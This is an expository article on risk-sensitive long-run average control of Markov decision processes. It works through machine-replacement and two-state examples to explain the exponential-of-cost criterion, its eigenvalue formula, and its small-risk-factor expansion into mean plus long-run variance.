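# Risk-sensitive exponential-of-cost objectives in long-run average control

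## What is long-run average control, and what does an average leave out?

Long-run average control is the study of how to run a random system indefinitely at a low average cost per period. It is part of operations research and control theory, and is usually applied to queues, warehouses and machinery. At regular intervals, a decision maker observes the system, takes an action and incurs a cost. Most of the theory ranks ways of running the system by their average cost alone. Risk-sensitive control, a branch developed since the 1970s, instead uses a criterion based on the exponential of the total cost, which takes into account how much the cost varies as well as its level.

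### A machine that wears out

The textbook case is a deteriorating machine. In *Markov Decision Processes*, Hillier and Lieberman describe a manufacturer who inspects one key machine every week and records its state as good as new (0), slightly worn (1), badly worn (2) or inoperable (3). The transition probabilities give the chance of each change in state over a week if the machine is left alone. A new machine becomes slightly worn with probability 7/8, and badly worn or inoperable with probability 1/16 each. A slightly worn machine stays as it is with probability 3/4, and becomes badly worn or inoperable with probability 1/8 each. A badly worn machine becomes inoperable with probability 1/2.

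The manufacturer has three possible actions. It can do nothing if the machine has not failed, overhaul a badly worn machine to return it to condition 1, or replace a machine in any condition to return to condition 0. Each pair of state and action has a cost per period. Defective products cost $1,000 a week in condition 1 and $3,000 in condition 2, an overhaul costs $4,000 including lost production, and a replacement costs $6,000.

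A model of this kind is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the cost and the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier. The modeller has to choose a state that makes this true. If a machine's age affected its chance of failing, for example, age would have to be part of the state. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly define the state as all the information that bears on the decision. Puterman and Chan (2021), in *Examples and Applications*, model a queue in the same way. The state is the number of jobs waiting or in service, the action is how fast to serve, and the cost is the expense of serving at that speed plus a charge for delay.

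In the machine example, the $1,000 for defective products is an expected cost, and the actual cost will be higher in some weeks and lower in others. Replacing the random cost with its expected value does no harm when only the mean matters, but it loses relevant information when fluctuations matter too.

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the decision maker has observed so far. It may depend on the whole history, change over time or randomize between actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state and never changes. One example is "overhaul in condition 2, replace in condition 3, otherwise do nothing." In finite models under the average criterion, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies. This is useful because the storage needed for a history-dependent rule grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

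The long-run average cost of a policy is

limsup as T → ∞ of (1/T) × E[total cost over the first T periods].

The definition uses the limsup, the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, because a plain limit may not exist. The lecture *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* gives an example with two states, one with a reward of 2 per period and the other −2. If a policy stays 1 period in the first state, 3 in the second, 9 in the first, 27 in the second and so on, its running average keeps swinging between about 1 and −1. Under a stationary policy in a finite model, the limit exists. Those who minimise costs use the limsup and those who maximise rewards use the liminf, which is the pessimistic choice in both cases.

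Long-run control uses average cost because the total over an infinite horizon is usually infinite under every policy, so it can't be used to rank them. The other common remedy is to discount later costs, but Puterman and Chan point out that this makes little sense for something like a server that someone adjusts every second, where a cost an hour from now matters as much as a cost now. Tian and Shone (2026), for example, minimise average cost for a single repairer who travels between machines at different sites, each of which wears out at random.

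### Why the start drops out

Once the manufacturer has fixed a stationary policy, the machine's condition follows a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. A chain is irreducible if it can get from any state to any other. A state is transient if the chain may leave it and never come back. If the manufacturer never replaced the machine, conditions 0, 1 and 2 would be transient, and the chain would end up in condition 3 and stay there. If the manufacturer replaces the machine in condition 3, the chain keeps returning to every condition and is irreducible.

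An irreducible chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities π that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. This means that π_j is the sum over i of π_i × P_ij, where P_ij is the probability of moving from i to j. Each π_i is also the long-run share of time that the chain spends in state i, and 1/π_i is the average time between visits to it. The average cost is then the sum over all states of each state's cost times its share of time. Hillier and Lieberman calculate this average for four policies.

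| Policy | Shares of time in conditions 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Replace in 3 | 2/13, 7/13, 2/13, 2/13 | $1,923 |
| Overhaul in 2, replace in 3 | 2/21, 15/21, 2/21, 2/21 | $1,667 |
| Replace in 2 and 3 | 2/11, 7/11, 1/11, 1/11 | $1,727 |
| Replace in 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2, 7/16, 1/32, 1/32 | $3,000 |

The second policy wins. Overhauls stretch the average time between replacements from 6.5 weeks to 10.5, and that more than pays for them.

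Nothing in the table depends on the condition of the machine on the first day. If no week can cost more than $6,000, a disastrous first year adds at most $312,000. Spread over ten years this is $600 a week, over a thousand years it is $6, and in the limit it is zero. The same goes for any finite run of bad luck and for whatever the system costs while it passes through transient states. But for the average not to depend on the starting state, the chain must have only one group of states in which it can end up. With two such groups, the average would depend on which one the chain entered, so theorists commonly assume that every stationary policy leads to a single group. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) describes this unichain assumption as standard for average-reward problems.

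The long-run average is unaffected by costs over any finite period. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, imagine a warehouse manager who has found an ordering rule with the best possible average cost. The manager could follow any other rule for any finite time, then switch to the good one, and still have the best average. In their smallest example, the system leaves its first state immediately and never returns, and the decision maker can collect a reward of either 100 or 1 on leaving. Both choices are optimal by the average criterion. Lewis and Puterman break such ties with the bias, which adds up how far the expected rewards in the early periods depart from the long-run average. But the bias is still an expected value, so it doesn't capture the spread of costs around their mean, which the average also leaves out.

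### Two policies with the same average

A decision maker who looks only at expected cost is risk-neutral and has no preference between a certain bill of $100 and a coin flip between no bill and one of $200. (Puterman and Chan give this example with winnings.) Most people do have a preference. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) offer a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1,000, which have equal means, and expect most people to take the certain 50. The spread is easy to see in a one-off choice like this, but in a system that runs forever, some of it comes from the order in which the costs arrive and is harder to see.

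A two-state example shows this. State A costs 0 per period and state B costs 1. The decision maker chooses between a switching policy, under which the system changes state with probability 0.5 each period, and a sticky policy, under which it changes state with probability 0.1. The chosen policy applies in both states. If the decision maker could choose separately for each state, they could lower the average cost by using the sticky policy in A and the switching policy in B. Both chains are symmetric, so each spends half its time in B. Under either policy, the cost in a typical period is 0 or 1 with equal probability, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25.

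| | Switching | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per period | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of one period's cost | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average length of a spell in B | 2 periods | 10 periods |
| Chance that a spell in B lasts 10 periods or more | 0.2% | 39% |
| Chance that 10 given periods all cost 1 | 0.1% | 19% |

A firm that goes under if it pays the cost ten consecutive times should care a great deal about the last row, but the average criterion gives it no reason to prefer either policy. In *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, a survey of four decades of work, Biswas and Borkar (2023) say a main motive for the whole field is that criteria based only on the mean put no weight on fluctuations around it.

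Under either policy, the realised average, and not just the expected one, converges to 0.5 with probability one as the horizon grows. But the total over T periods, which is what a firm has to pay, typically differs from 0.5T by an amount that grows like the square root of T, and the difference is much larger under the sticky policy.

To separate the policies in the long-run average, a penalty has to depend on how the costs of different periods move together, and it has to keep accruing as the horizon grows. Penalising the variance of one period's cost doesn't work, because this variance is 0.25 in both columns. Penalising the variance of the total over a fixed stretch at the start, say a hundred periods, does separate the policies over that stretch. But the penalty is a single finite amount, so it vanishes when the decision maker divides by T, as the cost of the disastrous first year did.

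### The moment generating function

Probability theory has a tool with both properties. The moment generating function of a random cost Z is E[exp(λZ)], taken as a function of the number λ. Expanding the exponential shows where the name comes from:

E[exp(λZ)] = 1 + λE[Z] + (λ²/2)E[Z²] + (λ³/6)E[Z³] + …

The n-th derivative of the moment generating function E[e^{λZ}] at λ = 0 is the n-th moment of Z. The function is finite for every λ when costs are bounded, as the machine's are, but for some unbounded costs it is infinite for some λ.

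The logarithm of the function is even more useful because its derivatives at 0 are the cumulants of Z. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is E[(Z − mean)³], which is positive when the long tail extends toward high costs.

Let Z be the result of a coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which is the cost of a single period in the two-state example. Then E[exp(λZ)] = (1 + e^λ)/2. The first derivative of its logarithm is e^λ/(1 + e^λ), which at λ = 0 equals the mean, 1/2. The second derivative is e^λ/(1 + e^λ)², which at λ = 0 equals the variance, 1/4. The third is e^λ(1 − e^λ)/(1 + e^λ)³, which is 0 at λ = 0 because the coin is symmetric. So for small λ the logarithm is close to λ/2 + λ²/8. At λ = 0.1 this gives 0.05125, which matches the exact value to five decimal places. A biased coin that costs 1 only a tenth of the time has first three cumulants 0.1,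 0.09 and 0.072. The third is positive because the cost is usually zero and occasionally large.

The logarithm suits a long horizon because it makes the contributions of independent costs add. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the expectation of exp(λZ₁)exp(λZ₂) is the product of the two expectations, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Each cumulant of the total cost of T flips is therefore T times that of one flip. The logarithm also grows in proportion to T, so dividing it by T gives the value for one flip.

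Under the switching policy, the costs are independent fair coin flips if the first state is also a fair coin flip. Under the sticky policy they are not independent, and the total cost already has a different distribution after two periods. With the same fair start, the two-period total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under the switching policy, and 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 under the sticky policy. The mean is 1 under both, but the variance is 0.5 for switching and 0.9 for sticky. At λ = 1, the logarithm of the moment generating function is 1.24 for switching and 1.40 for sticky. Applied to the total cost, this function reflects the bunching of costs, which the average and the one-period variance do not capture.

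Penalizing fluctuations in cost is easy over two periods because the total cost is a finite sum. How should a decision maker penalize them when there is no last period at which to compute the total?

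## What does the exponential-of-cost objective measure?

A decision maker can judge a system with no last period by first pretending that there is one. Over T periods the total cost is an ordinary random amount with a moment generating function. Converting that function into a cost per period and then letting T grow gives the risk-sensitive average cost of a policy:

J_λ = limsup as T → ∞ of (1/(λT)) × log E[exp(λ × total cost over the first T periods)].

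λ is the risk factor, positive for a risk-averse decision maker and negative for a risk-seeking one. The formula is undefined at λ = 0, where J_0 denotes the ordinary average cost.

### A certain amount per period

Without the limit and the division by T, the formula is (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], the entropic risk measure of a random cost Z. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*, call it the certain equivalent, because a decision maker who ranks random costs by E[exp(λZ)] is indifferent between Z and a certain cost of this amount. For example, the coin flip between no bill and a bill of $200 is as bad as a certain bill of $105 at λ = 0.001 per dollar, or $143 at λ = 0.01 per dollar.

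The exponential gives high-cost outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Each extra unit of cost multiplies an outcome's weight by e^λ, so ten extra units multiply it by e^(10λ). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ puts the result back in units of cost, so a cost known in advance keeps its own value. The division is needed because the logarithm alone is close to λ × E[Z] when λ is small. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration*, leave it out, so their risk-sensitive cost equals λ × J_λ and has to be divided by λ before it approaches the ordinary average cost as λ goes to zero.

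The division by T has to come after the logarithm. Dividing the total by T first would apply the entropic risk measure to the running average, which converges to its mean under a fixed policy, so the penalty for fluctuations would vanish in the limit. Applying the exponential to the total instead makes the penalty grow roughly in proportion to T, so it remains after the division.

The switching policy, which changes state with probability 0.5, and the sticky policy, which changes state with probability 0.1, show this. The table gives the entropic risk measure of the total cost, divided by T, when λ = 1 and a fair coin flip chooses the first state.

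| Horizon T | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Sticky | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.854 | 0.897 | 0.902 |

Over one period the policies are identical. The gap between them appears as the horizon becomes long enough to include the sticky policy's long spells in the high-cost state, and it remains at longer horizons.

The objective uses a limsup, as the ordinary average cost does, because the cost per period can oscillate forever under a policy that stays in each state for longer and longer spells. For stationary policies in finite models, the limit always exists. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2008) proved this in *Contractive Approximations for the Varadhan's Function on a Finite Markov Chain* for every chain with finitely many states, whatever its transition probabilities.

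### Howard and Matheson's argument for the exponential

The objective goes back to Ronald Howard and James Matheson's 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the paper gave the field its name, and many authors now use "risk-sensitive" to mean that the entropic risk measure is used.

Howard and Matheson worked with rewards, but their reasoning carries over to costs. They started from what they called the delta property: if every outcome of a gamble rises by Δ, its certain equivalent also rises by Δ. Someone with this property judges a gamble the same way whatever they have already paid or earned.

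Suppose that someone ranks random costs by the expected value of f(cost), where f is a smooth, increasing function, and that adding any constant Δ to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged. Then f(x + Δ) must equal a × f(x) + b, where a and b depend on Δ but not on x. Differentiating gives f′(x + Δ) = a × f′(x), so the slope of f changes by the same factor over every step of length Δ. Because this holds for every Δ, the slope must be either constant or exponential. A constant slope means risk neutrality, and an exponential one leads to the entropic risk measure.

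Howard and Matheson defended the delta property as a useful approximation, though they thought that few people would accept it in all circumstances. A firm near bankruptcy, for example, shouldn't evaluate a gamble as it would with ample cash. The property's large practical benefit is that the decision maker doesn't need to include accumulated cost in the state. Since exp(λ × (past + future)) = exp(λ × past) × exp(λ × future), past costs multiply the value of every option by the same factor and don't affect the choice.

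### Properties of J_λ

For λ > 0, J_λ is never below the average cost. The exponential is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives E[exp(λZ)] ≥ exp(λE[Z]). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the entropic risk measure of Z is at least E[Z]. This holds when Z is the total cost over any finite horizon, so it still holds after dividing by the horizon length and taking the limsup. For small λ, J_λ exceeds the average cost by about λ/2 times the long-run variance.

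J_λ also never falls as λ rises. For 0 < λ < μ, raising a positive number to the power μ/λ is a convex operation, so Jensen's inequality gives E[exp(μZ)] ≥ (E[exp(λZ)])^(μ/λ). Taking logarithms and dividing by μ shows that the entropic risk measure at μ is at least as large as the one at λ. In *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) proved that, for a fixed stationary policy in a finite model whose chain mixes well enough, J_λ is a real analytic function of λ. This means that a power series describes it near every point, so it has no jumps or corners.

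If the cost per period always lies between m and M, then so does J_λ, however large λ becomes, because the total cost over T periods and its certain equivalent both lie between Tm and TM.

Adding a constant b to the cost of every period, such as a fixed rent that a firm pays under all its policies, raises each policy's J_λ by exactly b, so the order of the policies stays the same. This is the delta property applied period by period.

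The risk factor λ has units of one over cost, so its value depends on the currency unit. A firm that moves its accounts from dollars to cents multiplies every cost by 100 and must divide λ by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk. The product λ × total cost is then unchanged, and the certain equivalent is 100 times larger, which is the same sum of money. In general, multiplying costs by k and dividing λ by k multiplies J by k. We therefore can't tell how cautious someone is from "λ = 1" without knowing the unit. For the manufacturer with a $6,000 replacement cost, 1 per thousand dollars is a moderate risk factor, but 1 per dollar would give a week with a replacement a weight of e^6000.

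Doubling the costs while holding λ fixed usually more than doubles J. The new value is twice what J would be with the original costs and a risk factor of 2λ, and J is usually higher at 2λ than at λ.

J is additive across independent costs because the logarithm of the moment generating function is. At λ = 1, two independent systems under the sticky policy have a joint J of 1.803, twice the value for one system (0.902 after rounding). If the two always changed state together, they would be equivalent to one sticky system with doubled costs, and J would be 1.897. The average cost is 1 per period in both cases, but J is 0.09 higher in the second because the systems enter the expensive state together.

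### Why a reward is not just a negative cost

Under the ordinary average criterion, minimising a cost and maximising its negative are the same problem. With the exponential they are not, as both Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz and Biswas and Borkar stress. Let C be the total cost and R = −C the same thing counted as a reward. Suppose someone keeps the formula, with λ > 0, and maximises

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] = (1/λ) log E[exp(−λC)].

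The right-hand side is minus the entropic risk measure of C at the risk factor −λ. Maximising it is the same as minimising the cost objective with a negative risk factor, which makes the decision maker risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

In the two-state example, the ranking of switching and sticky reverses when λ changes sign. At λ = 1, J is 0.620 for switching and 0.902 for sticky, so a cost minimiser chooses switching. At λ = −1, the values are 0.380 and 0.098, so someone who maximises the negated cost under the same formula chooses sticky, because long spells in the free state now count for more than long spells in the expensive state.

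A risk-averse maximiser has to flip the sign inside the exponential as well, and maximise −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)]. Howard and Matheson did this, so a positive coefficient in their formula means risk aversion for rewards. Bäuerle and colleagues also maximise rewards but keep the plus sign, so a positive coefficient in theirs means risk seeking. Anyone using a formula from this literature should check both conventions first.

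### A formula for a fixed policy

Computing J_λ from the definition would require the distribution of the total cost over ever longer horizons. A much shorter method, which Howard and Matheson also found, works for a fixed stationary policy. Let P_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j under the policy, and c_i the cost of a period in state i. Write u_T(i) for E[exp(λ × total cost over T periods)] when the system starts in i. Over zero periods the total cost is zero, so u_0(i) = 1.

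With T + 1 periods left, the system incurs c_i, moves to some state j, and has T periods left from there. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

u_{T+1}(i) = exp(λc_i) × Σ_j P_ij u_T(j).

The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* give the same recursion with a choice of action at each step. Each step multiplies the column of values u_T by one fixed matrix, the tilted matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is exp(λc_i) × P_ij. This is the transition matrix with each row scaled according to the cost of its state. Its rows no longer add up to 1, so it isn't a transition matrix. After T steps, u_T(i) is the sum of row i of the T-th power of the tilted matrix.

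How fast do the powers of such a matrix grow? If the chain is irreducible, the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative entries, says that the tilted matrix has a positive eigenvalue ρ that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value. It also says that the corresponding eigenvector v has only positive entries. Let a be the smallest of these entries and b the largest. Every 1 in the starting column u_0 then lies between v_j/b and v_j/a. Multiplying by a matrix without negative entries preserves these inequalities, and each multiplication turns v into ρv. After T steps,

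ρ^T × v_i/b ≤ u_T(i) ≤ ρ^T × v_i/a.

Now take logarithms and divide by λT. The terms with v_i, a and b are fixed numbers divided by T, so they vanish as T grows, and what remains on both sides is

J_λ = (log ρ)/λ.

Like the ordinary average, J_λ doesn't depend on the starting state. This relies on the chain being irreducible, because the starting state can affect J_λ when some states are transient. Howard and Matheson also assumed that the chain was aperiodic, meaning that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1, but the bounds above hold without that assumption.

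The eigenvector has a meaning too. Writing v_i = exp(λh_i) turns the eigenvalue equation into

exp(λ(J_λ + h_i)) = exp(λc_i) × Σ_j P_ij exp(λh_j),

which is the multiplicative Poisson equation. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

J_λ + h_i = c_i + (1/λ) log Σ_j P_ij exp(λh_j).

The last term of this equation is the entropic risk measure of h in the next state, whereas the risk-neutral version has the expected value of h there. The equation fixes h only up to an added constant, so only differences in h matter. The difference h_i − h_j is the one-off cost that would be as bad as starting in state i instead of state j. Biswas and Borkar give an explicit formula for v, scaled so that v_z = 1 at a chosen reference state z. For any other state i, v_i is the expected value of exp(λ × excess cost), where the excess cost is the sum of each period's cost minus J_λ until the chain first reaches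 z.

### The two policies, exactly

For the switching policy, the tilted matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.5) for state A and (0.5e^λ, 0.5e^λ) for state B. The eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix add up to its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiply to its determinant. The determinant here is 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is the trace:

ρ = (1 + e^λ)/2.

The costs are independent coin flips, so this is the moment generating function of a single flip. J_λ is 0.5125 at λ = 0.1 and 0.620 at λ = 1.

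For the sticky policy, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1e^λ, 0.9e^λ). The trace is 0.9(1 + e^λ) and the determinant is 0.81e^λ − 0.01e^λ = 0.8e^λ, so the eigenvalues solve

ρ² − 0.9(1 + e^λ)ρ + 0.8e^λ = 0.

The larger root is

ρ = ½ × [0.9(1 + e^λ) + √(0.81(1 + e^λ)² − 3.2e^λ)].

At λ = 0.1 this is 1.0626. Its logarithm is 0.0607, and dividing by λ gives J_λ = 0.607. At λ = 1 it is 2.4638, and J_λ is 0.902.

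| Risk factor λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_λ, switching | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.620 | 0.931 |
| J_λ, sticky | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.902 | 0.989 |

The values in both rows rise from the mean toward 1, the highest cost per period. A very risk-averse decision maker sees little difference between the policies, because either could in principle leave the system in state B for the whole horizon.

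The first row of the eigenvalue equation for the sticky policy, 0.9v_A + 0.1v_B = ρv_A, gives v_B/v_A = (ρ − 0.9)/0.1. At λ = 1 this ratio is 15.64, and its logarithm is 2.75, so starting in B instead of A is as bad as a one-time extra cost of 2.75. Biswas and Borkar's formula gives the same ratio as a sum over the possible lengths of a stay in B. Each period in B costs 0.098 more than J_λ = 0.902, which multiplies the exponential by 1.103, and the chain stays in B with probability 0.9. Each term in the sum is therefore 1.103 × 0.9 = 0.993 times the one before, so the sum is finite but large. Under the switching policy, h_B − h_A is exactly 1, the cost of the first period, because the next state doesn't depend on the present one.

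The paths that determine J_λ depend on λ. On one path, the sticky system starts in B and never leaves. Each period, the path's probability is multiplied by 0.9 and its weight by e^λ. At λ = 1 the product of these factors is 2.446, against 2.464 for all paths together. That path alone would give J = 0.895, close to the full 0.902, although its probability over a hundred periods is less than one in 30,000. At λ = 0.1 the product is 0.995, so the path's contribution shrinks each period, while the sum over all paths grows by a factor of 1.063. Paths that visit both states then make up nearly all of the total.

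Howard and Matheson's example of a taxi driver who works in three towns shows the same effect on a larger scale. In each town the driver can cruise, wait at a taxi stand or, in two of the towns, wait for a radio call, and each trip pays between 0 and 18. The policy of always going to the stand has the highest average reward, 13.34 per trip. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1, however, its certain equivalent is only 4.07 per trip, which Howard and Matheson describe as the most that such a driver should pay for the right to make one more trip when many remain.

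The low figure comes from trips that start and end in the third town. In their matrix, such a trip pays only 2, and a driver waiting there has a 1 in 8 chance of getting one. The case in which the driver makes only these trips would contribute a factor of e^(−2)/8 per trip, which by itself corresponds to a certain equivalent of 2 + log 8 = 4.08. So the criterion values the driver's whole career almost as if it consisted of these trips alone, with an adjustment for how unlikely that is. This happens because the coefficient is large enough to make a trip that pays 2 weigh about 1.2 million times as much as one that pays 16. A driver who found that absurd would need a much smaller coefficient.

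### Continuous time

When a system runs in continuous time, an integral of the cost rate replaces the sum over periods, and Biswas and Borkar define the objective as

J_λ = limsup as T → ∞ of (1/(λT)) × log E[exp(λ × ∫₀ᵀ c(X_t) dt)],

where X_t is the state at time t and c(X_t) is the cost rate in that state. For a finite irreducible chain, let Q be the matrix of transition rates, with diagonal entries that make each row add up to zero. Over a short time δ, the tilted matrix is close to the identity matrix plus δ × (Q + λD), where D has the cost rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. J_λ is then the largest eigenvalue of Q + λD divided by λ. No logarithm appears, because that eigenvalue is already a growth rate.

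If the two-state system changes state in continuous time at rate 0.1, spells last 10 time units on average, as under the sticky policy, and the eigenvalue is ½ × [λ − 0.2 + √(λ² + 0.04)]. J_λ is then 0.618 at λ = 0.1 and 0.910 at λ = 1, slightly above the sticky policy's values in discrete time.

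## Why does a small risk factor give mean plus variance?

The largest eigenvalue of the tilted matrix gives J_λ exactly, but it doesn't show which features of the cost matter. When λ is small, two ordinary statistics come close to fixing the answer:

J_λ ≈ μ + (λ/2) × σ².

Here μ is the average cost per period and σ² is the long-run variance, the limit of Var(total cost over T periods)/T as T grows. The factor λ/2 is the extra average cost per period that a decision maker would accept to reduce the long-run variance by one unit.

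### The expansion over a fixed horizon

Let Z_T be the total cost over T periods under a fixed stationary policy. Its cumulants give the power series of the logarithm of its moment generating function:

log E[exp(λZ_T)] = λE[Z_T] + (λ²/2)Var(Z_T) + (λ³/6)κ₃(Z_T) + …,

where κ₃ is the third cumulant. Dividing by λT gives

(1/(λT)) log E[exp(λZ_T)] = E[Z_T]/T + (λ/2) × Var(Z_T)/T + (λ²/6) × κ₃(Z_T)/T + …

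The series only needs the moment generating function to be finite near λ = 0, so it does not depend on Markov chains. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, write the first two terms in this form for continuous-time costs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write them for rewards, with the variance subtracted, and add that the exponential criterion is mathematically easier to handle than the variance it approximates.

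When a fair coin flip picks the first state, the sticky policy's mean term is 0.5 at every horizon, but its variance term keeps rising for a long time.

| Horizon T | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Var(Z_T)/T, switching | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Var(Z_T)/T, sticky | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 2.15 | 2.25 |

At T = 2 and λ = 0.1, the first two terms for the sticky policy sum to 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.5225, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

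### Letting the horizon grow

J_λ is defined by letting T go to infinity with λ fixed, and λ becomes small only afterwards. Letting T go to infinity in each term reverses this order and can give a different result. Suppose a coin flip in the first period puts the system forever in state A, where the cost is 0 per period, or state B, where it is 1. Then E[exp(λZ_T)] = (1 + e^(λT))/2, so J_λ = 1 for every λ > 0, while the expected average cost is 0.5. Here Var(Z_T)/T is T/4, which has no finite limit.

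For a finite irreducible chain, the two orders agree because the largest eigenvalue ρ of the tilted matrix is an analytic function of λ. The eigenvalues are the roots of the matrix's characteristic polynomial, whose coefficients are analytic in λ because they are sums and products of terms like exp(λc_i) × P_ij. A simple root of such a polynomial, meaning one that doesn't coincide with another, varies analytically with λ. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that ρ is simple when the chain is irreducible. Bäuerle and colleagues base their proof that J_λ is analytic on this argument.

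The sticky policy's eigenvalue formula contains the square root of 0.81(1 + e^λ)² − 3.2e^λ. This expression is 0.04 at λ = 0 and positive for every real λ, so the two eigenvalues stay distinct. If it reached zero, they would meet, and the square root would have no power series around that point.

Analyticity then licenses the interchange in three steps.

1. If the chain is also aperiodic, every other eigenvalue is smaller than ρ in absolute value, so high powers of the tilted matrix behave like ρ^T times a fixed matrix. Starting from state i, E[exp(λZ_T)] equals ρ^T × (a_i + an error that shrinks exponentially in T), where a_i depends on λ and on the starting state but not on T. This is also true for complex λ in a small disc around 0.

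2. Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives log ρ + (log a_i)/T plus a negligible error. As T grows, this converges to log ρ at a uniform rate over the disc.

3. When analytic functions converge uniformly on a disc, their derivatives at the centre converge too. The derivatives of the left side at 0 are the cumulants of Z_T divided by T, so each of these converges to the corresponding derivative of log ρ.

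Since J_λ = (log ρ)/λ and log ρ is 0 at λ = 0, the result is

J_λ = μ + (λ/2)σ² + (λ²/6)κ₃ + …,

where κ₃ now stands for the limit of κ₃(Z_T)/T. The starting state enters only through (log a_i)/T, which vanishes. In a periodic chain, a_i cycles through a few values as T increases, and it vanishes in the same way.

The sharpest general version is in Kontoyiannis and Meyn's *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, which allows a state space of any size, provided that the cost is bounded and the chain approaches its stationary distribution at a geometric rate. They prove that E[exp(λZ_T)]/ρ^T converges exponentially fast to a solution of the multiplicative Poisson equation, for all λ in an explicit interval around 0 and for complex λ close to that interval. This is stronger than convergence of log E[exp(λZ_T)]/T, which allows large errors in the expectation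 itself. They also prove that log ρ is analytic for these λ, with second derivative σ² at 0. They credit earlier results under stronger assumptions to Miller, who proved the corresponding large-deviation estimates for finite chains, and Nagaev, who proved an early version of the convergence theorem for chains that mix equally fast from every starting point.

### The long-run variance from autocovariances

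The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms. Let γ_k be the covariance between the costs of two periods that lie k periods apart, when the chain starts from its stationary distribution. Among T periods there are T − k such pairs, and each pair counts twice, so

Var(Z_T)/T = γ_0 + 2 × Σ_k (1 − k/T) × γ_k, with k running from 1 to T − 1.

In a finite irreducible aperiodic chain, γ_k shrinks geometrically in k, so the factor 1 − k/T makes no difference in the limit:

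σ² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …).

The first term is the one-period variance, and the rest measures how costs in different periods move together.

In the two-state example, γ_0 is 0.25 for both policies. Under the switching policy, the state in each period is independent of the state in the next, so every other γ_k is 0 and σ² = 0.25. Under the sticky policy, each step multiplies any deviation from 50/50 probabilities by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so γ_k = 0.25 × 0.8^k. The sum 0.8 + 0.8² + … is 4, so σ² = 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2.25, nine times as large as under the switching policy.

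### The long-run variance from the Poisson equation

Adding up autocovariances is awkward when the chain has many states. A system of linear equations, one for each state, does the same job:

h_i = c_i − μ + Σ_j P_ij h_j.

This is the additive Poisson equation, the risk-neutral counterpart of the multiplicative Poisson equation. In vector form it is h = c − μ + Ph, where (Ph)_i is the expected value of h in the next state when the present state is i. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) notes that h is unique up to an added constant for an ergodic (irreducible and aperiodic) chain. If we choose the constant so that h has stationary mean 0, then h_i is the expected total excess of cost over μ across all future periods when the system starts in state i.

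Let X_t be the state in period t. The equation rewrites each period's excess cost c(X_t) − μ as h(X_t) − (Ph)(X_t). Summing over T periods and regrouping gives

Z_T − Tμ = h(X_0) − h(X_T) + Σ_t [h(X_{t+1}) − (Ph)(X_t)].

Each bracket is a surprise, the difference between the value of h at the new state and the value that someone who knew the previous state would have expected. Surprises have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances simply add. The two terms outside the sum are bounded and drop out after division by T. What remains is the stationary variance of a single surprise:

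σ² = Σ_i π_i × [h_i² − ((Ph)_i)²].

For the sticky policy, the equation for state B is h_B = 1 − 0.5 + 0.9h_B + 0.1h_A. By symmetry h_A = −h_B, so h_B = 0.5 + 0.8h_B, which gives h_B = 2.5 and h_A = −2.5. Starting in B instead of A adds 5 to the total expected cost in the long run. Ph is 2 in state B and −2 in state A, so σ² = 6.25 − 4 = 2.25. For the switching policy, h is 0.5 in B and −0.5 in A, and Ph is 0 in both, so σ² = 0.25. Both variances agree with the autocovariance method.

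Agrawal, Prashanth and Maguluri (2024) list both formulas in *Markov Chain Variance Estimation* and, citing Maigret (1978), write that they have been standard since at least the 1970s. The Poisson version is convenient in control because h is the relative value function, which policy iteration already computes at every step. Policy iteration is a standard method for finding the policy with the lowest average cost. *Differential TD Learning for Value Function Approximation* (2016) points out that the variance in the central limit theorem depends on the same function.

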